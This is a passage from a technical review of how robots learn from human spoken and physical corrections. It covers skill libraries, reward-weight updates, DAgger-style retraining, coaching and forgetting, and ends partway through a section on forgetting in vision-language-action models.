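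The kind of sentence can also indicate how far to generalise. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which state what is good or bad. They suppose that a helpful speaker chooses the sentence with the greatest value over the next $H$ choices the listener will make:

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

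Suppose the instruction "Go left" is worth 1 on the present trip but only 0.2 on each later one, because the laptop will have moved. The description "Coffee ruins electronics" is worth 0.8 now, because the arm has to work out the path itself, and 0.7 on each later trip. If the owner is thinking only of this trip ($H = 1$), the instruction is better, at 1 compared with 0.8. Over four trips ($H = 4$), the description is better, averaging 0.725 per trip compared with 0.4.

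In an online experiment, 99 people played guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. They could choose an instruction or a description from menus. They preferred instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when more patches lay ahead, and 96 of them used both.

An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present, while a description suggests a more general lesson. Software that inferred the speaker's time frame in this way averaged 0.94 on later choices. Software that took the words literally averaged 0.79, and two versions that assumed a fixed time frame averaged 0.83 and 0.91.

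"Don't spill on the laptop!" falls between the two kinds of correction. It is phrased as an order, but it mentions a harm to avoid and doesn't specify a route, which is a reason for the robot to apply it beyond the current trip. "Go round the left" gives much less reason to do so. FLEX has no separate step for making this distinction and leaves it to the language model.

### Combining words with a push

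An owner standing close enough might push the robot's arm away from the laptop while saying, "Careful!" The push shows how far to move but not why. It leaves the arm farther from the laptop, but perhaps also higher and closer to the edge of the table.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use each signal to interpret the other. One language model picks out the features the sentence is about. Another estimates how much each weight should change, and how sure it is. The software then updates each weight as follows:

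$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}\,\Delta\Phi_i + \frac{1}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}\,\mu_i$$

$\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change the push made to feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the change in weight that the sentence suggests. The uncertainty $\sigma_i^2$ is large when the words are vague. $\Lambda_i$ is the weight's resistance to change, which is high for features the sentence isn't about.

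For the distance to the laptop, $\Lambda$ might be 1. If the owner says "Stay away from the laptop", the uncertainty might be 0.1. The weight then changes by 91% of the change inferred from the words plus 9% of the change inferred from the push. If the owner only says "Careful!", the uncertainty might be 9, and the shares become 10% for the words and 90% for the push. For a feature unrelated to the sentence, such as the distance to the edge of the table, $\Lambda$ might be 100. The push then counts for about 1%, so that feature's weight hardly changes.

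QuickLAP's main test used a driving simulator with a real steering wheel, in which 15 non-experts corrected a car that came too close to traffic cones. The car learned weights significantly closer to the intended ones with QuickLAP than with steering alone or words alone. Participants found QuickLAP more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. In a smaller study, 12 experts corrected a robot arm, and words alone did about as well as words and pushes together. However, the language model in the "words alone" version still received a description of what the push had changed, and a version without that description did worse in simulation.

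Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that the push mattered more for the non-experts because they often spoke indirectly. For example, "Move to the right lane" doesn't name any of the car's features. The push can also make up for errors in speech. One participant said "coin" instead of "cone", and the software still found the right object because there was a cone on the road and no coin. Another said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle, and the words kept the software from learning the wrong lesson. These are single incidents, and the researchers did not measure how well QuickLAP handles contradictory signals in general.

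Each correction took roughly three to six seconds to process, including about one second of recording, so it would mostly help on the next trip.

### "A bit slower"

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a system for sentences that only say how the next path should differ from the last one, such as "even further away". FLEX can't use that correction, and QuickLAP needs a physical push along with the words.

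They first trained neural networks on pairs of robot paths, each with a sentence describing the difference, such as "move faster". The networks turn each path into a list of numbers $\phi$ and each sentence into another list $\psi$. Training arranges these so that adding the sentence to a path gives roughly the numbers for the improved path, $\phi + \psi$. When a user comments on a path, the software treats the comment as a preference for the improved version and adjusts a reward function $r$ to make that preference likely:

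$$P(\text{improved} \succ \text{original}) = \frac{e^{r(\phi+\psi)}}{e^{r(\phi+\psi)} + e^{r(\phi)}}$$

The software also learns from what the user didn't say. Someone who says "move farther from the stove" could have asked for more speed instead, so distance from the stove is probably what bothers them most. It therefore learns to score the improvement they asked for higher than others they could have requested.

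Ten people tried this with a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They gave feedback in sentences for half of the study, and for the other half they watched two paths at a time and chose the better one. Each choice gives at most one bit of information, like the "good" and "bad" keys. Their ratings were 23.9% higher on average with sentences, and they spent 11.3% less time on each answer, including typing. Nine people were satisfied with the time efficiency of sentences, and one with that of choosing between paths. But eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for sentences.

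Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, had the software show the path on which the user's comment should be most informative, instead of a random one. This raised ratings by another 8.31%.

The system interprets the direction of a correction better than the amount. Training keeps the list of numbers for every sentence at about the same overall magnitude, so "a bit slower" and "much slower" represent changes of nearly the same size. The user has to repeat the comment until the speed is right. The system also handles only objects that appeared in its training data, so in a new kitchen it might correctly interpret "slower" but not "farther from the laptop".

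### Checking what the robot has learned

Watching the arm isn't enough to tell what the robot has understood, so the robot can also show what it expects. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that learned to sort objects into bins by watching a person. Each time the person picked up an object, the robot looked toward the bin where it predicted the object would go. It could also turn more slowly when it was less sure. The teacher could see from a wrong glance what to demonstrate next, and from a run of correct ones that it was probably time to stop.

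The researchers tested the idea with simulated teachers, 87 people teaching an on-screen character, and people teaching a real robot. They found that the feedback could give teachers a better idea of what the robot had learned and make its learning more accurate. With the real robot, the feedback worked better when people knew what the glances meant. Some who didn't know thought the robot was just acknowledging them or looking where it needed to look.

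A glance reveals only one prediction, about the object in the person's hand. Because FLEX's features have names, a designer could have the robot state its rule, as in "I'll keep drinks away from electronics." The owner could then point out that the kettle is electric too, before the rule stops the arm from bringing water to it. The statement would have to come from the edited list of features, because a language model working from the owner's sentence alone might state a rule that the robot isn't using.

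### When the robot has no feature for it

Sometimes the owner cares about something the robot doesn't measure. In simulations, Huang and colleagues removed a feature that a learner needed, so it couldn't learn the task from any number of examples. The simulated teachers greatly overestimated how well it was doing unless they received feedback, which let them tell that it was failing. The more sophisticated teachers could also use the feedback to narrow down which feature was missing.

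QuickLAP works only with features that its designers chose beforehand. The driving tests used up to six, including speed and the distances to cones and puddles. If a passenger steers away from bright headlights because they dislike them, the software may change its weights for lane position and distance to other cars, because it has no weight for glare. This would change how the car drives in ways unrelated to headlights.

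FLEX can write a new feature, but only from the information its program receives. For the arm, the program receives the positions and labels of the objects and the position and angle of each joint. This is enough for "keep the cup level" or "stay away from the candles". If the owner says, "Quietly, the baby's asleep," the program has no sound to measure. The language model might instead write a feature that measures how slowly the arm moves, which could help, or its distance from the nursery, which wouldn't stop the cup from clattering onto the table.

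## How can a correction be kept as a written rule or a piece of code?

A robot that can't turn "Quietly, the baby's asleep" into a feature can still store the sentence, or an edited version, as text. Before the next task, its software adds the text to the input of a language model, which then takes the correction into account when planning, with no change to the network weights.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls each entry in such a library a skill, meaning a package of know-how that the robot's software can load or call. For example, after having trouble with a drawer, a robot might store a note to approach the handle from below, or a program called `open_drawer`. VLAs often ignore sentences added to their instructions, so the systems described here use a language model instead of a VLA to write the robot's plan or program.

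### From a failed attempt to a stored skill

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* describes ARCHITECT, a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a new program for each task. The model works with ready-made functions for finding objects, planning grasps and moving the arm, and needs no demonstrations. If the task is to stand a box of pasta on a shelf, the process goes like this:

1. The model looks up the available functions, the arm's position and a description of the scene. It writes a small program for each part of the job, such as grasping the box, and a short main program that runs them in order.
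2. The arm carries out the program while the software records an execution trace, which shows what each function call did. A vision-language model checks the camera image to see whether each stage worked.
3. If a stage failed, a person explains what went wrong. The language model uses the trace to find the part of the program responsible and rewrites it.
4. The model also turns the correction into a skill and adds it to the library. Before it writes another program, the software loads the whole library into its input.

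In one case, a person told the robot to keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf, not to let go while the box could still fall, and not to finish while still holding it. The model turned these instructions, which did not specify a distance or force, into a skill called "Guarded Place on Surface" that applies to any object and any surface of uncertain height. The skill includes a few lines of code that move the arm above the surface, lower it by up to 25 centimetres until it meets a force of about 5 newtons (roughly the weight of half a kilogram), and only then open the gripper.

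CorrectVLA would have turned the same complaint into a downward push of fixed size, which would be wrong for a shelf of a different height. The stored skill stops on contact, so nobody has to estimate the distance.

### What the stored skills achieved

The researchers tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks with a real arm, running ten trials of each. They also tested a version in which a VLM wrote the corrections. These are six of the tasks, with the average for all eight:

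| Task | π0.5 | ARCHITECT, VLM corrections | ARCHITECT, human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Put a block in a basket | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Put a baseball in a bucket | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Close a drawer | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Remove a cloth, then put the banana under it on a plate | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 36% | 38% | 81% |

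π0.5 did slightly better with the banana, by one trial in ten, and clearly better with the block. Its training had prepared it well for simple picking and placing. It failed every time at closing the drawer, a task on which human corrections brought ARCHITECT to 90%.

The comparison with π0.5 favours ARCHITECT because ARCHITECT had up to five practice runs on each task, each corrected by an expert, before the scored trials. The comparison between human and VLM corrections is better evidence of what the person contributed. Its result is consistent with CorrectVLA, where VLM-written corrections failed, although ARCHITECT did complete some tasks with VLM corrections.

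Most of ARCHITECT's remaining failures came from the module that plans grasps. A stored skill can include an instruction to grasp a cup by its rim, but it can't make that module more accurate.

These trials tested ARCHITECT on the tasks for which it had received corrections. To test whether the skills help with a different task, the researchers had six people teach the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then move on to the pasta box task. With an empty library, the robot asked for help an average of 4.67 times per trial. With the skills from the same person's cup session, it asked an average of 0.83 times, and three of the six people didn't have to correct it at all. When nobody was allowed to help, the robot failed the pasta task in all six cases without the skills, but succeeded in four of the six with them.

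Six people are too few to show how large the benefit is. Four successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 96%. Even if the skills made no difference and each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. The drop in requests for help is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the researchers chose the two tasks because the tasks could go wrong in similar ways, so the result is little evidence of whether lessons learned with a cup would help with laundry.

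The number of corrections may matter too. The robot failed with the box for two of the three people who had corrected the cup task only once, but succeeded for all three who had given more corrections. People don't correct a grasp that happens to work during teaching, so the library contains no correction for it when the same grasp fails later.

### Choosing the lesson that applies

ARCHITECT gives the model all of its skills every time. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, an earlier system that instead chooses among its skills.

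DROC uses the language model GPT-4 to decide whether a correction concerns the plan, like "You should open the drawer first", or a movement, like "Move a little bit to the right". For movements, GPT-4 also works out which earlier step the words refer to. For example, "Keep going" continues the last correction, while "Now you can continue" returns to what the arm was doing before the corrections began. LILAC could not tell the two kinds of correction apart or work out which earlier step a correction referred to.

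After the task, GPT-4 writes down whatever might be useful again. This could be a limit of the robot (it can hold only one thing at a time), a preference (the user likes milk better than Coke) or a detail of movement, such as how far to pull a drawer.

To find the right lesson for a new task, GPT-4 first picks out past tasks with a similar meaning. The software then compares images of the objects and takes the lesson from the closest match. For example, if the robot has opened one drawer with a handle and another with a knob, and now has to open one with a horizontal handle, the task descriptions are nearly identical, but the images show which grip to reuse. Images can also mislead. In a test of hanging cups on a rack, the robot had to turn upright cups over first, so it needed the lesson from a cup in the same position rather than one of the same colour.

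DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round as Code as Policies, an earlier program-writing system that treated each correction as a new instruction. After two rounds, DROC needed few or none. On new tasks related to old ones, it needed an average of 0 to 0.67 corrections, depending on the kind of knowledge involved, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that only looked up old plans. But three of the researchers gave the corrections in the movement tests, and they knew better than household users would which corrections DROC could use.

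### Turning single remarks into general skills

A stored correction can also become a new command. In *Vocal Sandbox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that helps people fill gift bags. If someone asks it to pack the candy and it has no function for packing, it asks the person to teach it. The person might answer, "Pick up the candy; go above the bag; drop it." A language model turns this into a function:

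`pack(object): pickup(object); goto(GIFT_BAG); release()`

The function has a placeholder where the candy was, so it can also pack a toy car. It still always uses a bag, so packing things into a box would take another lesson. A screen shows the planned steps, and the person confirms them before the robot moves.

Eight non-experts used the system and two simpler versions for a total of 23 hours. They taught the full system 17 new functions, spent 22.1% less time supervising it and saw 67.1% fewer failures. Part of the improvement came from letting users click on an object in the camera image when the robot couldn't find it. A version that learned only from spoken lessons failed significantly more often. A follow-up system, *ProVox* (2025), also suggests helpful actions to the user.

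MEMO, the system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, combines corrections from many people. Twenty participants watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks and gave 224 corrections over 12 hours. MEMO stored a reworded version of each correction. It also stored the code from successful steps, with specific positions replaced by placeholders. In the background, a language model merged entries about the same action and objects. Several corrections about different doors could then become one `open_door` function that takes the handle's position and the door's size as inputs.

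On five new simulated tasks, with no further help, the arm succeeded 78% of the time with merging and 42% without it. The researchers then used the same library on a real arm and allowed up to five corrections per attempt. Merging added only one success in 25 trials, raising the rate from 84% to 88%, but it reduced the average number of corrections from 2.2 to 1.52. A version of DROC with the same feedback succeeded 60% of the time and needed an average of 2.76 corrections.

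### When the robot picks the wrong rule

MEMO ranks its stored entries by how closely they match what the robot is about to do:

$$r = \frac{\lambda_1\cos(q_{\text{act}},v_{\text{act}})+\lambda_2\cos(q_{\text{obj}},v_{\text{obj}})}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

A network turns the names of actions and objects into lists of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Here, $q$ describes the robot's next action and its object, $v$ describes the action and object in the stored entry, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each match counts.

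Suppose the coffee arm is about to carry soup. Its rule about carrying cups has a similarity to this task of 1.0 for the action and 0.4 for the object, while its rule about rinsing soup bowls has 0.2 and 0.9. If action and object count equally, the carrying rule scores higher, 0.7 to 0.55. If the object counts three times as much, the rinsing rule scores higher, 0.725 to 0.55, and the arm may set off without the carrying rule's advice about the laptop.

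MEMO files a correction under the action and the objects the robot is handling, so the laptop, which the arm never handles, doesn't affect this calculation. For general advice, MEMO has a shared label that isn't tied to any action or object, but the language model has to classify the advice as general when it files it.

Irrelevant entries can make a robot less successful. Without merging, MEMO's simulated arm succeeded at pouring from a can only 40% of the time, because it retrieved advice that had nothing to do with pouring. Merging removed that advice, and the arm succeeded every time. Similarity between tasks may also be a poor guide to which entries are useful. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues on 12 robot tasks, success averaged 1.67% with no stored experience, 16.39% with code and notes from similar tasks, and 18.33% when the researchers deliberately assigned the same material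 to the wrong tasks.

A language model may also fail to follow a rule that is in the library. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on computer tasks such as software development and document processing. Each model saw a skill's name and a short description, and had to open the full text itself. Three of the models opened the relevant skill in only about a third of tasks with one set of supporting software, but in 65 to 71% with another. Even after opening the skill, the best model met only 64% of the skill's requirements on average, weighted by importance. Newer models may do better, and loading the full text every time, as ARCHITECT does, means no skill goes unopened. The program may still not follow the skills, so an owner shouldn't treat a stored rule as a safety limit.

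### Rules that contradict each other

One person may tell a robot arm to carry cups high, and another may tell it to carry them low. MEMO settles such conflicts by discarding corrections that disagree with code that has worked. This is a sensible way to catch bad advice about opening a toaster, because success can be judged by whether the door opens.

MEMO is less suitable for preferences and rare accidents because it stores code as successful when the robot finishes a step and nobody intervenes. If the coffee arm crosses the laptop ten times without spilling while the owner is in another room, the library could store code for the short path as successful. That code would conflict with the owner's earlier warning, and merging might remove the warning. Pooling corrections from different people also assumes that there is one right answer. A home robot would need to record who gave each correction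 and ask that person before discarding it.

### A library that grows too large

ARCHITECT loads every skill, which works while there are few of them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested how well language models choose from libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy held steady up to a certain library size, then dropped sharply. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey that plots these results, accuracy was 96 to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64 and 78% with 128. At the rate MEMO's participants gave corrections, there would be more than 128 corrections after about seven hours, though the participants were watching a robot try one task after another.

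Li found that similar skills caused much of the confusion, and that having the model choose a category before choosing a skill helped. A home robot could first choose "serving drinks" and then look only at the rules filed there. But the rule about the laptop would also have to be filed under "clearing the table".

Merging keeps the library small, but a language model can damage good rules by rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise the lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

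Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. For the coffee arm, "carry open drinks around electronics" might become "keep away from electronics", which would stop the arm from bringing its owner the phone. MEMO may get better results with merging because it combines only entries about the same action and objects, and checks them against working code. Zhang and colleagues recommend the more cautious design of keeping the original records and not rewriting the lessons after every event.

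### Rules that go out of date

In its tests, DROC learned that the white shelf was full. This helps the robot when it puts books away, but the fact stops being true as soon as somebody takes a few books out.

Some changes also reverse. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulated households in which one person fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. The person's belongings moved during each illness, for example from the kitchen to the bedside, and a robot had to find them. In some versions, a language model kept written notes and revised them every night. In others, the robot kept a record of where it had seen each object.

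With notes alone, the share of moved objects that the robot found in the first room it checked fell by 51 or 66 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, depending on how the model kept the notes. It fell by 48 or 63 points on the first day of the second illness, so the notes had preserved almost nothing useful. With the record of sightings, the drop shrank by about half, from between 47 and 59 points in the first illness to between 25 and 31 in the second. This part of the study covered only three households. The problem was that the notes left out the cause of the moves. In a larger test, a week after the first recovery, the model had 426 notes placing objects in their sick-day rooms, and none of them mentioned illness. Many gave a time of day instead. Even when the researchers told the model the cause, a later revision dropped it in seven of eight runs.

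The same could happen to the owner's correction if the library kept only "go round the left side of the table" and not the reason, which was a laptop. The arm would keep making the detour after the laptop had gone. Storing the owner's original words and the date with the rule would help, and takes little space. Wang and Srivastava's full record of sightings needed less than 75 kilobytes a day.

Qin and colleagues point out that a library that checks skills only when adding them will keep a flawed skill until something revises it. Some systems therefore demote a skill after repeated failures. That would catch a grasp that no longer works, but not the unnecessary detour, because the robot still delivers the coffee.

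### Reading, editing and deleting what the robot has learned

The owner can stop the detour by opening the library and removing the rule. ARCHITECT's skills have headings for when to use them, how to use them, and what to watch for, so a person can see that "Guarded Place on Surface" applies to trays as well as shelves and narrow it if that is wrong. Changing the 5-newton limit takes more knowledge because it is set in a line of code.

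Users can edit a robot's written rules without typing. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a robot with a numbered list of rules about what to remember. When the user gives feedback, a language model adds, changes, merges or removes rules. It is instructed to copy unrelated rules unchanged and to avoid making any rule too general. One example rule is to remember what the robot was doing whenever the user tells it to stop, which a stop button alone does not record.

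Deletion is simple in ARCHITECT because the model rereads the library before writing each program, so the next program can't use a deleted skill. A correction trained into a network can't be removed this way because it isn't stored as a separate line. In MEMO, a single correction may have shaped both a merged rule and a piece of stored code, and both would remain if only the original sentence were deleted. The library would have to record which corrections went into each entry and rebuild the affected entries without the deleted correction.

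## How can a correction be trained into the robot's neural network?

A robot can also store a correction in its network's weights, so it doesn't have to search a library before it acts. But behaviour cloning needs movements to copy, and "Don't spill on the laptop!" doesn't describe any. The software must either work out what the arm should have done, and when, or train a network that outputs words.

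### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

The usual way to train a policy on corrections predates the use of language models in robotics. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a weakness of behaviour cloning. An expert's recordings cover only the situations the expert gets into. When the trained policy makes a small error, it reaches a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in familiar situations, it can average as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps. In a 100-step task, a policy that errs once per thousand familiar steps could average up to 10 errors per attempt, compared with 0.1 if one error did not make others more likely.

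Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), repeats three steps:

1. The current policy attempts the task, and a computer records the situations it gets into.
2. An expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The software adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A policy that only copied a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each of which added one lap of data, the kart no longer fell off.

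The mathematics also indicates where the method is weak. If $J$ is the total cost of an attempt, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then after enough rounds

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and $u$ is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the coffee arm, $u$ is small if it drifts toward the laptop, because an expert could still steer it away, but large if it tips the cup, because even an expert cannot put the coffee back.

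DAgger also takes a lot of work from the expert, who has to supply an action for every recorded moment. Liu and colleagues note that people are bad at supplying these actions for robots. People are used to adjusting a movement as they see and feel its effects, which they can't do with a recording. But they can usually say what went wrong.

### Turning the sentence into a movement

OLAF, a 2023 system by Liu and colleagues, is a form of DAgger in which a language model replaces the expert. The user watches the robot, presses a stop button if the robot seems unable to finish, and types what it should have done. Because people take a second or two to notice a mistake and react, OLAF treats the last 15 time steps, about two seconds, as faulty and the earlier steps as correct. The language model, GPT-4, then chooses a better movement from a list to replace the faulty part.

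In one example, the arm has to pick up a square nut by its handle and place it on a rod. The prompt gives GPT-4 the gripper's position as (−7, 7, 97) and the handle's as (−16, 13, 83). The three numbers are positions along the forward-back, left-right and up-down axes, so the handle is 9 units behind the gripper, 6 to its right and 14 below it. The list has eight options: a movement of 20 units in either direction along each axis, or a turn in either direction. The user has told the robot not to close the gripper yet and to "move backwards to aim at the handle first". GPT-4 chooses option 4:

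$$\delta = (-20,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ -100)$$

This means 20 units back and no other movement or rotation, with the gripper open (−100).

Based on the coordinates alone, lowering the gripper would have been at least as sensible, since the largest gap is vertical. The user's word "backwards" determines the choice. It also compensates for GPT-4's mistake of placing the handle to the left of the gripper.

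When a correction is vaguer, the coordinates can show which way to move. In another prompt for the same task, the user says only to aim at the nut. The gripper is at (21, 3, 90) and the nut is at (−11, 13, 83). The nut is 32 units behind the gripper and no more than 10 units away along either of the other axes, so the obvious choice is to move back.

The software adds the chosen change to the robot's action at each faulty step, $\hat a_t = a_t + \delta$, and leaves the earlier movements unchanged. It then retrains the policy by behaviour cloning on both the original demonstrations and the altered recordings. Asking GPT-4 about every step separately took about 15 times as many queries and raised success on the nut task only from 59.0% to 60.7%.

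### How much the words contributed

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 20.0% across simulated and real tasks. On four simulated tasks, average success with verbal corrections alone was 63.8%, compared with 46.0% for a policy trained on the same recordings with the mistakes left in.

More than half of that gain did not depend on what the user said. Average success was 55.4% when GPT-4 chose movements from the coordinates without a correction, though the user still helped by stopping the robot at the right time. Short corrections such as "Move closer to the cup" raised the average to only 57.4%, while detailed ones that named a direction raised it to 63.8%.

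On a real arm, the user typed corrections and an experienced operator also took over by remote control. Success rose from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another. However, the policy used for comparison was weak because it had trained on the robot's mistakes along with the recoveries. If the robot had dropped an object, for example, that policy could learn to drop it again. The method in *Robot Learning on the Job* is a stronger baseline because it gives little weight to movements just before a takeover. In simulation, combining it with OLAF raised average success by only about one point, from 87.4% to 88.3%. Verbal corrections are therefore most useful when nobody can take over the controls, as is usual in a home.

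OLAF's policy works from camera images, but GPT-4 received only numbers, so the method needs the position and angle of every relevant object. The simulator supplied these in the simulated tasks, and on the real arm a separate program estimated them from images. The researchers also had to write a description of each task for the prompt.

The list of movements works better for a gripper that is slightly out of place than for the coffee arm. A detour round a laptop takes several movements in different directions, and it may have to begin more than two seconds before the owner presses the button.

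### Training the part that issues commands

*Yell At Your Robot* avoids converting words into movements. Its high-level policy outputs short commands, so the sentence a person speaks to override it can be used directly as a training label. Shi and colleagues saved each correction with the camera images from that moment and the two seconds before. They then trained the high-level policy on these corrections and its original data, which made it more likely to issue the same command in a similar situation. They left the low-level policy unchanged.

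They collected corrections, retrained, and repeated the process with the improved robot. These are the results with nobody speaking:

| Task | Rounds | Corrected segments collected | Size relative to original data | Gain in success at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 3 | 2,028 | 5% | 20 to 45 points |
| Making trail mix | 3 | 292 | 4% | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 2 | 348 | 11% | 15 to 25 points |

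The original data contained many corrections, but the high-level policy rarely issued any before it was retrained. Afterwards, it output commands such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. When the task was wiping a plate, it directed the sponge to the left, right and bottom more often, and the robot wiped more of the surface.

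In bag packing, the success rate rose with each round and approached the rate the robot had reached with a person correcting it live. Better commands could not raise it much further, because a person watching the robot is about as good a source of commands as it could have. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from improving the low-level policy, which had also limited how well the live corrections worked.

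One way to raise the limit is to teach the low-level policy a wider range of commands. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) used a VLM to write more detailed labels for existing recordings, and randomly substituted them for the usual task descriptions during training. Some labels described small motions, and others gave positions in the camera image. A policy that doesn't recognise an object by name might still pick it up if the command gives its coordinates.

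### Training on coaching in 2026

Physical Intelligence has used spoken coaching in two ways. Black and colleagues included step-by-step commands from human supervisors in the original training of π0.5. The later π0.7 learned from coaching how to load an air fryer. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned that model to serve as its own high-level policy, which takes the robot's observations, the task and the instructions so far and produces the next instruction. Past instructions are useful because a closed air fryer can look the same before and after a potato goes in.

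That robot still needs a second network to give it instructions while it works. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the effect of coaching into the policy, so that it needs only the original request. In their simulated kitchens, robots often completed part of a long task and then stalled, for example after picking up a mug. Without intervention, 97% of stalled attempts made no further progress in the time allowed.

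The coach was a VLM, not a person. It used camera images to choose the next unfinished step from a list of short instructions worded like those in the policy's training data. When a robot stalled, giving it the correct next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, an increase of 10.5 percentage points. Those figures imply a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most stalls continued even with the correct instruction. Rewording the original request made almost no difference, and naming the wrong step lowered the rate of finishing the whole task. The correct instructions worked because of their content, whereas several VLAs in Park and colleagues' tests ignored free-form corrections. The familiar wording may explain the difference.

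Tao and colleagues then kept only the coached attempts that succeeded. They replaced the coach's instructions in those recordings with the original request and fine-tuned the policy on them, mixed with older demonstrations. The policy had one part that predicted future camera images and another that turned the predictions into movements, and they changed only the first. They compared the result with other uses of the same policy on 18 long tasks in unfamiliar kitchens:

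| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% |
| Original, with the coach giving instructions live | 41.9% |
| Fine-tuned on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned on coached successes | 56.8% |

Live coaching made the robot worse. The coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the robot failed alone, but it must also have spoiled many that the robot would have completed. Training on coached attempts still made the robot better, because discarding the failures removed the bad coaching from the training data. The simulator identified the successful attempts automatically, but a household robot would need another way to do this. Success reached 59.3% with a coach that read the state of the kitchen directly from the simulator, and no home robot has access to that information.

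### Learning to need fewer corrections

Training can also make a robot quicker to respond to corrections in general. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), Liang, Xia and colleagues had 35 non-experts teach simulated robots, including a robot dog and several kinds of arm, by typing to them. The language model PaLM 2 turned each message into a reward function, and a planner turned that into movement. Users could give up to seven rounds of feedback on a task. The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 299 conversations that ended in success.

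The fine-tuned model learned to continue a conversation to its end, including what the user would probably say next. Before each reply, it wrote eight possible continuations. The software picked the one that reached success in the fewest turns and sent the first piece of code from that continuation to the robot. It repeated the process after the user's next real message.

On tasks that were not in the training data, success rose from 39.4% to 66.3%. In successful conversations, users sent an average of 1.9 messages, down from 2.4, counting the original instruction. In a smaller test on two real robots, success rose from 53.8% to 75%.

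Liang and colleagues also trained a version to skip the conversation and go straight to the final code, which gave it less practice at responding when it was wrong. It succeeded on the first attempt 41.7% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the version trained on whole conversations. But only 17.8% of its conversations succeeded after a correction, compared with 31.5% for the other version.

The quality of the teachers also mattered. The researchers labelled conversations from the most successful quarter of users "top-user", and at run time the model treated every user as a top user. On the two robots used for this comparison, leaving out the label cut success on unfamiliar tasks by 10.5 points. Training only on the top users' conversations cut it by 21.7 points, so the other users' conversations were still useful.

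A second round of fine-tuning brought no further improvement, unlike the repeated rounds in *Yell At Your Robot*. Liang and colleagues suspect that the new conversations were too similar to the old ones. They also measured how quickly a robot responds to correction, not whether it remembers a particular one. So the owner of the coffee arm might have to explain less about the laptop, but could still have to explain it again the next day.

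### What the network forgets

Every weight in a network can affect many behaviours, so training the arm to avoid laptops might make it worse at folding towels. Researchers call a severe loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes tests in which two VLAs, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, learned sets of simulated tasks one after another.

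The researchers measured how far success on each task fell after the robot learned later ones. If $s_0$ is the success rate on a task just after the robot learned it, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the rates on the same task after each of $n$ later ones, the forgetting is

$$F = s_0 - \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

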